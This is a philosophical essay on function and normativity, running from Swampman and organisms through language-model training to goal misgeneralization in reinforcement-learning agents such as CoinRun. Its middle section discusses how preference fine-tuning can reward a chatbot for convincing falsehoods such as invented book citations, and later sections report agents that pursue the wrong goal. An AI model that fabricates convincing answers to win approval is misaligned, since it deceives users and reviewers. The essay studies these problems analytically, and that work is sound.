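In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact molecular duplicate of him. This creature, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but he has no ancestors and no maker.

For Millikan and Neander, the function of a heart depends on its history, so Swampman's heart has no function. Foot and Thompson may have to agree, since Swampman was not born to members of any life form. On the organisational account, his heart does have a function because, although lightning produced it, his body now maintains it and its pumping maintains his body. Bedau could say that pumping is good for Swampman, and Tugby could say that his heart has the same powers as anyone else's. By Bauer's criterion, he has at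 least some norms, because his cells correct copying errors as ours do.

We give up less than it may seem if we deny that Swampman's heart is for pumping blood, though many people think it obviously is. His heart still pumps, he would still die without it, and it still has the causal-role function of moving his blood. If it began to fail, a surgeon would have as much reason to save him as to save anyone else. We only have to deny that his heart is there because earlier hearts pumped blood, and everyone agrees that this is false.

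Faults give us another reason to accept it. Suppose the lightning had instead made a creature with blood vessels that squeeze the blood along by themselves and a lump of muscle in its chest that never beats. Apart from the lump's resemblance to our own hearts, nothing seems to make it a failed heart rather than a lump that was never supposed to pump. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues more generally that the leading theories that claim to do without history rely on it. For example, he thinks that the causal-role theory needs history to make sense of dysfunction.

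Swampman's mind is a bigger problem. If the content of a belief depends on functions, and functions depend on history, then Swampman has no beliefs when he first asks the way home. He might soon acquire some, because on Garson's generalised theory the connections in his brain can gain functions as he learns. But it is hard to believe that he has no thoughts until then. This may be a good reason to reject teleosemantics, but we could reject it and still accept what Millikan says about hearts.

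### Does needing something mean that one ought to have it?

Mossio and colleagues say that a living system "must" do certain things because otherwise it would stop existing. But an ice cube must stay below freezing or it will melt, and nobody thinks that it ought to stay frozen. This "must" only states a condition for the ice to go on existing. An organism, unlike an ice cube, helps bring about the conditions it needs. But to conclude that it ought to do so, we seem to need the further premise that it ought to go on existing.

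A flame also helps to bring about the conditions it needs, since it has to stay hot and burning keeps it hot. When someone blows out a candle, the flame ceases to exist, but nothing has gone wrong. Mossio and colleagues might point out that a flame's parts have no functions, but their account grounds norms in closure, and a flame has closure. Because an organism has different parts, we can say what each one contributes, but that doesn't add a reason for the whole to continue. So if there is no "ought" for the flame, the account doesn't explain why there should be one for the heart.

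A tumour has more structure than a flame. As it grows, many of its cells run short of oxygen and release signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them. The vessels bring oxygen, which keeps the cells alive, and they go on releasing signals. The tumour depends on the patient's body for all this, but Mossio and colleagues don't require a self-maintaining system to be independent of its surroundings. So the signals arguably have the function of attracting blood vessels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers describe the normal functioning of cancers, and that this is a problem for theories that distinguish function from malfunction.

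An organisational theorist could reply that the tumour is part of the patient, and that it is dysfunctional because it damages the patient's organisation. That is true, but a drug that stops the blood vessels from growing likewise damages the tumour's organisation. Doctors have good reason to give the drug, and they don't have to weigh that reason against the tumour's need for oxygen. They side with the patient because the patient's life matters, not because the patient is better at self-maintenance.

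A tapeworm is certainly a system in its own right, though someone might still deny that a tumour is. Many tapeworms have hooks and suckers that hold them to the wall of the gut. Nearly every theory in this debate implies that the hooks are for holding on. Selection favoured them for it, they help to maintain the worm, holding on is good for the worm, and a tapeworm that can't hold on is a poor specimen of its kind. Yet none of this seems to give the host a reason to keep the worm. Some environmental philosophers think that the good of every living thing deserves moral respect, and they might say that we have a weak reason to spare it. But their view is a moral premise that we would have to add to the facts about the hooks.

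In *From Is to Ought*, Post suggests that we might discover that a biological norm just is some natural fact, even though we can't deduce an "ought" from facts like these. Similarly, we can't deduce that a cup of coffee is hot just from the energy of its molecules, but physicists rightly equate its temperature with their average kinetic energy because doing so explains a great deal.

Post admits that a new theory has to preserve enough of a word's old use. We can equate what the tapeworm's hooks are "supposed to" do with a natural fact and still meet this condition. But a prescriptive "ought" is about what someone has reason to do, and there are no such reasons in the tapeworm's case. If we keep the word without the reasons, it expresses only a descriptive norm.

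A creature's needs do sometimes seem to give us reasons to act. A dog needs food to stay alive, and its owner ought to feed it. But the owner also ought to relieve the dog's pain even when this makes no difference to how long it lives, and if the dog is dying in agony, it may be right to ask a vet to put it down, even though its heart and lungs are still keeping each other going. The owner's reasons come from how the dog's life goes for the dog, which is closer to Bedau's idea of an animal's good than to self-maintenance.

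## Does training give a machine functions?

Artificial neural networks fall somewhere between hearts, which nobody designed, and kettles, which people design. People build the networks for a purpose, but nobody plans their inner workings, which develop during a process called training. Some philosophers think that training is a kind of selection and gives parts of a network functions, much as natural selection gave hearts theirs. If so, when a chatbot confidently says something false, perhaps some part of it has failed to do what it is supposed to do.

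### Scoring and adjusting

A neural network turns an input into an output through a great many simple calculations. The results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which are more or less random at first. Chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on large language models, which are networks that engineers first train to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe this stage, known as pre-training. In simplified form, it goes like this:

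1. The training program takes a text that somebody wrote and gives the network the beginning of a sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is".
2. The network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2.
3. The program looks up the next word in the text and calculates a penalty *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that word. If the word is "Warsaw", the penalty is about 1.6. With a probability of 0.5, it would have been only about 0.7.
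4. For each weight *w*, the program works out how a slight change would affect the penalty, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The new weight is *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

After a vast number of repetitions, the network predicts text very well.

### Is this selection?

Training isn't selection by Neander's definition, which mentions genotypes and fitness. It also doesn't fit Millikan's main definition, which requires a lineage of copies. Training changes a single network, which doesn't have to outcompete other networks. But defenders of the etiological theory have long recognised other kinds of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in teleosemantics the relevant functions arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process".

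To identify a function, the philosopher Nicholas Shea looks for the process that stabilised a disposition. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that Shea recognises three such processes: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single system, and learning from feedback. Training a network looks most like learning from feedback.

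Garson's generalised theory is stricter, since it requires some competing items to outlast others because of what they do. Weights are poor candidates for such items, since training changes their values but doesn't usually discard any weights. Dispositions, such as a tendency to continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", are better candidates, because training strengthens some and weakens others.

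It is less obvious that these tendencies last because of what they do. An animal can learn by trial and error, whereas in the fourth step above the program calculates what a small change *would* do, without trying it out. So when the tendency to produce "Warsaw" first appears, it isn't there because of anything it has done, but the same was true of the first zebra's stripes. In later rounds, the network keeps the tendency only as long as it helps keep the penalty low. If the texts began to give "Kraków" instead, training would soon change it.

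In one respect, training fits the theory better than evolution does, because Cummins's objection that selection can't create new plans doesn't apply to it. In training, the score determines which changes occur as well as which ones last, so what a disposition achieves is even more clearly part of the reason it exists.

Training also involves a kind of competition. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so "Warsaw" can become more likely only if other words become less likely. The mechanisms inside the network also affect one another, because once one of them predicts a word well, the remaining penalty is too small to strengthen a rival much. This is much more like the competition between connections in a young brain than like hard rocks outlasting soft ones on a beach. If a disposition can count as something that lasts, training seems to pass Garson's test.

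### Functions inside the network

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) compares a trained network's weights to evolved structures, because both can encode the functions for which they were selected. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk Mallory gave at Umeå University in 2023, set out to apply the selection theory to Word2Vec, a simpler program that represents each word as a list of numbers.

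Coelho Mollo and Millière develop the argument furthest. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training favoured the state because it carries that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, even for a network that has only processed text, because what people wrote in that text depends on how the world is. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium even though we know about it only from what others have said or written.

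The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards only the prediction of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a network can predict words by tracking the world. Each situation can be described in a great many ways, so tracking situations can be more efficient than memorising descriptions.

Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It had no information about the board or the rules, but it developed internal states that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers altered one of these states to mark an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training seems to have favoured these states because they carried information about the board. If so, their function is to carry that information, and a state that marks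 an empty square as occupied is in error.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary text. Conversation lacks Othello's fixed rules and small number of pieces. They claim only that pre-training can produce such functions in some limited domains.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model that responds both to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When they raised the pattern's strength to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

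Beckmann and Queloz think this reply raises the question of whether the model has a concept of the bridge, since having a concept requires a distinction between applying it correctly and incorrectly. They mention two views about where the distinction comes from. On the first, it is enough that people can assess how the model applies the concept. On the second, the internal pattern must have the function of representing the bridge, and they think training can give it that function. The reply is a mistake on both views. On the second, it resembles a fuel gauge's reading when somebody holds the needle at "full".

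Beckmann and Queloz call concepts normative, but their argument needs only a descriptive norm. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly call theirs a "descriptive normativity". They also write that brain cells "malfunction" when they signal an edge where there is none. Their argument doesn't require calling such errors malfunctions, since a healthy frog can mistake a pellet for a fly, and an undamaged network can presumably also be wrong.

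Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that, on their theory, the internal states of a network without a history have no functions and represent nothing. They think this would be true even if engineers gave a new network random weights that happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly, so that it gave the same answers. They add that even brief training would begin to give its states functions. The case resembles Swampman, though the conclusion may be easier to accept for a chatbot, since fewer people are sure that a chatbot has thoughts.

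### Sydney or Canberra?

Suppose you ask a language model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and it replies with a fluent paragraph about Sydney. Has the model failed to do what it is supposed to do?

Williams argues that the answer depends on how engineers trained the machine. In pre-training, a language model's penalty depends only on how well it predicts the next word in the text. The procedure doesn't detect whether the most probable continuation is false, so it doesn't select against false ones. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would succeed at its task, because "Warsaw" would remain the most probable next word.

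A model that has only been through pre-training is therefore supposed to produce probable text. If most people who write such a paragraph about Australia name Sydney as the capital, then the model did what it is supposed to do by naming Sydney, and would have failed by naming Canberra.

Most chatbots go through further training, called fine-tuning. In one common method, human reviewers compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Engineers use these judgments to train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict what reviewers will like. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. When reviewers reject answers for being false or incoherent, Williams argues, training selects against those answers *because* they are false or incoherent. After fine-tuning of this kind, the model is supposed to say "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital,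 and it fails if it says "Sydney", even if most people would also have said "Sydney".

So the same sentence can be a success for one model and a failure for the other. Neither verdict implies that anybody ought to do anything. Williams describes "supposed to" as a metaphor here, and the account requires only that training favoured some outcomes over others.

A model as a whole may also have a different function from its parts. Williams points out that a pre-trained model might have to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It could start with an internal state that tracks the real capital and then output the wrong one, because such a writer would probably get it wrong. The internal state would be accurate and the output false, but both would be performing their functions.

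To find out whether a model works like this, Williams suggests altering its internal states to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately altering them to match the statistics of the words more closely. The change that improves the model's performance more would show which match the model relies on. In a 2023 experiment that partly tested this, researchers shifted internal states away from those that corresponded to a city's true location, and the models became worse at saying which country the city was in. But these models had only been through pre-training, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the answers, not their truth. The researchers also didn't test whether the models relied on word statistics instead.

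Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's words are about anything, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and pre-training is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has nothing to do with whether its states have meaning. This seems right, at least about functions, since a little recent selection could change what a bird's wing is for without changing its shape much.

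But fine-tuning need not replace the earlier function. Engineers usually limit how far it can move the model from its original behaviour, partly to keep its answers fluent. The finished chatbot may therefore have two functions: producing probable text and producing accurate text. The paragraph about Sydney would serve only the first.

### What reviewers reward

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post about their paper objected that humans judge success in training, just as they do when they tune a simple controller such as a thermostat. Human judgement doesn't seem to prevent training from being selection. Pigeon breeders judged which birds had the finest tails, and fantail pigeons have spectacular tails today because breeders liked them. But the comparison raises the question of what training selects *for*. Breeders favoured those tails because the tails pleased them, so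 perhaps fine-tuning favours answers because they please reviewers.

A chatbot may support its answer by citing a book that doesn't exist. A reviewer who doesn't look the book up may prefer this answer to a more modest one, and training will then strengthen the tendency to invent books. Frogs gained nothing by catching specks of dirt, but a false answer that fools the reviewer gets as much reward as a true one.

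If this happens often enough, the tendency exists because the answers were convincing. On the etiological theory, the chatbot would then be supposed to give convincing answers, and the invented book would count as a success. If reviewers instead check carefully, they approve answers because those answers are true, and Williams's conclusion holds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set this problem aside in their main example, in which judges rank answers only by how much truth they contain. In a footnote, they restrict their claim to domains where fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that human preference feedback should make a model better at conversation before it makes its answers more responsive to the facts. So a chatbot may be supposed to tell the truth about capital cities, where answers are easy to check, but only to sound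 right about obscure books.

A network's states might track something that doesn't correspond to any human idea. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because the history and success conditions of these systems are "alien", the content of their states may be partly or wholly alien too.

### Training or use?

Perhaps we should ask what people use a chatbot for rather than how they trained it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, argues that a system's function comes from the people who design, deploy or use it. The abstract defines two kinds of "deployment function":

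- a system has the function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X;
- a component has the function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's doing what it is deployed to do.

On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, even if it was trained only to predict text. So the paragraph about Sydney is a failure in any case.

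The second definition is meant to answer a worry that the abstract attributes to Hurshman (2024). Engineers don't know what most parts of a network do, so it is hard to see how their intentions could give those parts functions. The abstract's analogy is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, so, according to the abstract, forming the plates was a function of those minerals.

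It also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers mostly want to know why a model fails at the tasks we now give it, which may differ from what its training favoured. That is a good reason to be interested in deployment functions, but we can study how well a hammer holds a door open without concluding that this is the hammer's function. The first definition counts mere use, which makes it hard to distinguish what a thing is used for from what its function is.

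The abstract calls a system's deployment function "genuinely normative", on the grounds that the system is supposed to behave in a certain way. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to describe investment funds that don't exist. By the first definition, the chatbot's function is to produce these falsehoods, and it fails if it tells a victim the truth. Nobody ought to correct this failure. The torturer's thumbscrew has the same kind of standard. A company that sells a chatbot as a reliable source of facts may owe its customers accurate answers, but that obligation is the company's.

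Deployment functions also make it hard to explain how a broken part can malfunction. If a component has a function only when it contributes to what the system does, then a component that contributes nothing has no function and can't malfunction. Cummins's theory had the same consequence for ruined hearts. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. But a broken component's characteristic contribution presumably depends on what it, or others like it, did before. If so, the theory has to appeal to history after all, though it could be a history of use rather than training.

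We may not have to choose between the two sources, since Millikan lets an artefact have one function from its history and another from its maker's intention. Suppose a company intends its chatbot to tell the truth, but reviewers reward whatever sounds convincing during training. If the chatbot then invents a book, it seems fair to say that it is performing the function it got from training and failing to perform the one the company intended.

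### Mistakes that nothing corrects

False answers of this kind can be failures even if they are intrinsic to how the models work, just as Langley's launching apparatus had a function even though it was bound to fail. Some critics think such answers are not faults in the machinery. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), for example, hold in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that hallucinations are intrinsic to these models and "not mere implementation bugs". They define a hallucination as a claim that a suitably idealised person would not have drawn from reliable content on the question. Their definition also sets a descriptive standard, since it compares the model's claim with what a well-informed person could conclude.

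Reynolds raises a different doubt. Even if a model's internal states have content and can be in error, it doesn't follow that anything can detect and correct the errors. Reynolds calls this ability corrective control, and ascribes it to the whole arrangement of the model and any tools, records and reviewers that can affect its answers. If Poland moved its capital after a model's training had ended, a model working from its weights alone couldn't detect the change, but a chatbot that can search the news might. Similarly, a model that can run the code it writes may find that a test fails and revise the code, but one that can't run it has to leave the error in place.

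For Millikan, a thing can be supposed to do something even if nothing corrects its failures. A deaf ear can't repair itself, but it is still supposed to hear. For Bauer, a genuine norm requires ongoing, targeted correction. Training is very targeted, because it adjusts each weight according to its effect on the penalty, but this correction stops when training ends. By Bauer's criterion, a model that nothing now corrects would have only an ersatz norm of accuracy. Connecting it to a search engine might be enough to give the combined system a genuine one.

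Reynolds doesn't draw this conclusion, and the argument doesn't need genuine norms. It requires only that answers can be true or false, and that facts can affect them by some routes and not by others. Disconnecting the search engine would give us good reason to trust the chatbot less. But if the capital had moved to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would be false with or without the search engine.

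## What are we claiming when we say a machine has a goal?

Saying that a machine's parts are for something is different from saying that the machine itself is trying to do something. For example, we say that a chess program is trying to win, or that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. Closing the switch is the strip's function, but the strip has no goal. Only the whole system, including the heater, keeps the room at 20 degrees. The heating stays on longer if somebody opens a window and goes off sooner if the sun comes in. The system is goal-directed in a simple sense, because it tends to keep the room in a certain state despite disturbances by varying what it does.

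A thing can have a function or a goal without having both. If a thermostat's metal strip rusts solid, its function is still to close the switch, but the thermostat no longer keeps the temperature steady. A woodpecker spends its day looking for grubs, but the bird itself has no function. So even if training gives parts of a network functions, the network may have no goals.

### Learning from consequences

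Fred Dretske thought that only a system that learns can be an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird happens to peck at one, likes it, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. On his view, a thermostat isn't an agent, because its maker connected the temperature-sensitive strip to the switch.

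Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a program compared AlexNet's answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights. Some pattern of activity in the network presumably came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

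Butlin objects that AlexNet never learned from the consequences of its answers. Its engineers used supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer for each input and the system's answers don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score, called a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. A system called DQN learned to play Atari video games this way, with the game score as its reward.

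DQN had to learn that a move worth nothing now may lead to points later. It used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

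Suppose a system playing a game can either pick an apple, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or open a door, which earns no points but leads to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the system corrects each estimate by the whole error. When it first takes the treasure, the error is 10, so its estimate for that action becomes 10. The next time it opens the door, *R* is 0 but the error is 0.9 × 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9. That is more than the 1 point for the apple, so the system now opens the door because of the treasure that follows.

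Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

- learning is part of the reason why it responds to particular inputs with particular outputs;
- the process that shaped these responses is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

On this account, all and only agents have goals. The goals belong to whole systems, because only whole systems interact with their surroundings over many steps.

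Whether a machine has a goal then depends on its history. Suppose engineers record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. The copy plays just as DQN does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training took no account of where each move led. The copy is much like Swampman's heart, which pumps but has no function on Millikan's theory. But someone who only wants to predict the copy's moves has as good a reason to say that it is trying to win as they would with DQN.

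Butlin also denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning makes this less clear. When a chatbot writes an answer, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and a score for the whole answer may then shape its training. The chatbot seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency if we count each word as an output, but not if we count the whole answer as a single output with nothing after it. A model would more clearly seem to be an agent if engineers trained it on long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, and rewarded it only if the program worked at the end.

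Butlin uses "norm" to mean any non-arbitrary standard of success, so the norms that come with goals may be merely descriptive. His account is also better at identifying which systems have goals than what those goals are, because reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to reward, and several different things may accompany reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the goal as collecting a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

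In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them to pursue the wrong goal.

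The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only moved right, jumping at random. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin visible behind it.

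More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops as soon as the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the result may be a mouse that goes to the corner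 wherever the cheese is.

The proof shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the finding that a few random coins help a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if an ideal training method keeps choosing the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced a mouse with the wrong goal.

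### Did the agent malfunction?

Imagine a level where the coin lies on a ledge halfway along. The agent runs under it, reaches the wall, and jumps there until time runs out. Whether something has gone wrong depends on the standard we use.

The designers of CoinRun meant players to collect the coin. By that standard the agent is faulty, because it is supposed to collect the coin but can't do so reliably when the coin isn't at the end. But Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this kind of failure, so the agent did what they hoped for as experimenters even though it failed at the task they had set it. Capraru's bridge had different functions for the authorities and for a politician who wanted votes. Here the same people had two intentions, and the agent could satisfy only one.

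We could instead ask what training selected for. The agent's tendency to run right lasted because of its effects. When running right succeeded in training, the agent reached the right-hand end, got the coin, received the reward and finished the level all at once.

We can narrow this down by asking what caused the reward. The game gave points for touching the coin and none for reaching the wall, so touching the coin caused the reward, wherever the coin was, just as hearts spread because they pumped and not because they were red. On this reading, the function of running right is to get the coin. When the coin is on a ledge, the agent fails to perform that function but doesn't malfunction. Like a healthy sperm that never meets an egg, it is outside the conditions in which its predecessors succeeded.

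Someone who follows Neander might disagree. Neander thinks a toad's cells represent the stimulus they respond to, and the agent hardly seems to respond to coins. One part of its network, called the critic, estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game and found that the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If we go by what the agent responds to, perhaps it is only supposed to run to the right, in which case it succeeded completely.

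The critic also gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the end wall, but the part of the network that chooses actions moved the character straight through it. The same rewards had shaped both parts, yet the critic had learned to rate positions near the wall highly, while the other part had learned to go right. So we may not be able to find a single goal for the whole agent even if we know everything about its training.

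"The agent malfunctioned" is therefore true if we mean that it can't reliably do what the game's designers wanted, and false if we mean that it fails to do what training selected for, on either reading of that. Two people who disagree about whether it malfunctioned may just be using different standards.

Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method from their company to construct two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, getting the coin and going right. Both fitted the training levels, so a human intention decided between them. Someone only had to look at two pictures and choose the one that showed success. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

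Finally, we could judge the agent by what it needs to persist, as we judge living things on the organisational account. When a monster catches the character, the level ends, but the network that controls the character is undamaged. Once training is over, its weights stay the same whether it collects every coin or none. If the researchers still keep a copy, they may well do so because it missed the coin. By this standard the agent isn't supposed to do anything in the game, so missing the coin is neither a success nor a failure.

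Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar view from Aristotle's contrast between living things and artefacts. An AI system, however complex inside, gets its ends from its design, training and deployment, just as a bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. People can impose different ends at different levels of the same system, so these ends may conflict.

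### Goals as good explanations

After watching the agent for a while, we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to go right, but not by assuming it is trying to get the coin. Some philosophers think that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. Accepting a balboa used to be a mistake, but now the mistake is accepting a quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks this change takes effect immediately if the new owner chose the machine because it would accept balboas. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks the first balboa it accepts is neither a success nor a mistake.

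Many philosophers would accept this about drinks machines, but Dennett thinks it is also true of us. Suppose you want to sleep until 2401, and you build a robot to carry your body, find energy and avoid danger. The robot will have to make its own plans, and it may take up projects you would have hated. If its goals are still only borrowed from yours, Dennett argues, then ours are borrowed from natural selection, which shaped us to preserve our genes. But natural selection works without plans, so we have none to consult. When the evidence equally supports two accounts of what something is for, he thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right.

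Dennett still thinks we need to talk about functions, because otherwise we would miss patterns that help us predict and explain. He also thinks that what a thing is good at is often a better guide to its function than what its designers intended. The coin agent is good at running to the right, and if that is its function, its designers seem to have no grounds for complaint. Dennett can reply that their complaint is correct relative to their own intentions, and that no complaint about a machine could be correct in any deeper way.

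Langosco and colleagues make this approach more exact. They compare two hypotheses about a system: that it pursues some goal, and that it reacts in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. They generated paths through a 20-by-20 grid and scored how improbable each kind of path was under each hypothesis, so a lower score means a better fit. Paths straight to the goal's former location scored 14.1 on the goal hypothesis and 30 on the fixed-reaction hypothesis, so they count as goal-directed, although the goal is the wrong one. Paths that were random until they met a memorised route scored 72 and 69 respectively, so fixed reactions explained them slightly better.

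Some AI alignment researchers have suggested a related test, based on how briefly we can describe a thing. If a game has four buttons, it takes two bits to record each press, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 presses. But we could give someone who already has a map of the level a much shorter description: "the moves that get furthest right without dying", with corrections wherever the character did something else. If no description that leaves out the objective is nearly as short, we can say the moves are optimised for moving right. In the training levels, "the moves that get the coin" would work equally well. After the coin has moved, that description would need so many corrections that it would save very few bits.

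This test doesn't depend on history, so it can count Swampman's heart as optimised for pumping. But it depends on what people already know, since a description is short only for someone who understands its terms. It may also be too broad. We can describe where Bedau's pendulum comes to rest just by saying that it gets as low as possible, but the pendulum still doesn't seem to have a goal.

Even people who like this idea have doubted that it captures what "supposed to" means. We may be able to describe a heart briefly as optimised for pumping, but that doesn't seem the same as saying it is supposed to pump. The test does allow for some failures. If the agent gets stuck under a ledge in 3 levels out of 1,000, the shortest description is still "it goes right" with three corrections, and we can call those three cases failures.

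But when the agent kept missing the coin, we stopped mentioning the coin rather than recording hundreds of failures to get it. So on this approach, a thing can fail occasionally but not nearly always. Yet most sperm never fertilise an egg, and a vervet's eagle call could be false most of the time, and we still say what they are for. A summary of what usually happens can't explain this, but a history of selection can, because it singles out the rare successes.

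### Looking inside

A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may be looking for that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use such examples to criticise attempts to measure how goal-directed a system is. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than another for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one wandering at random.

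Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measure of it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. But how well a model fits may be objective once we have chosen the model. After we choose which goals to consider, the mouse's behaviour determines which of them predicts it best.

We may also be able to narrow down the possibilities by looking inside the machine. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from Project Telos, which looks for ways to detect goals in AI systems. The researchers told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model did worse on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests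 that it wasn't relying on a simple habit such as going right.

In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A user who had asked the model only to reach the goal square would call the detour a mistake, but someone predicting its next move might say it has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

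Arghal and colleagues then trained another network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. So the model may often have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate map, and someone watching only its moves could wrongly conclude that it wasn't heading there.

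This evidence is suggestive but limited. There are only four possible moves, so some moves would fit even an inaccurate map by chance. Simple changes to the model's internal activity also didn't reliably change its moves, so the network may have reconstructed a map that the model doesn't use.

### Does the machine have anything to lose?

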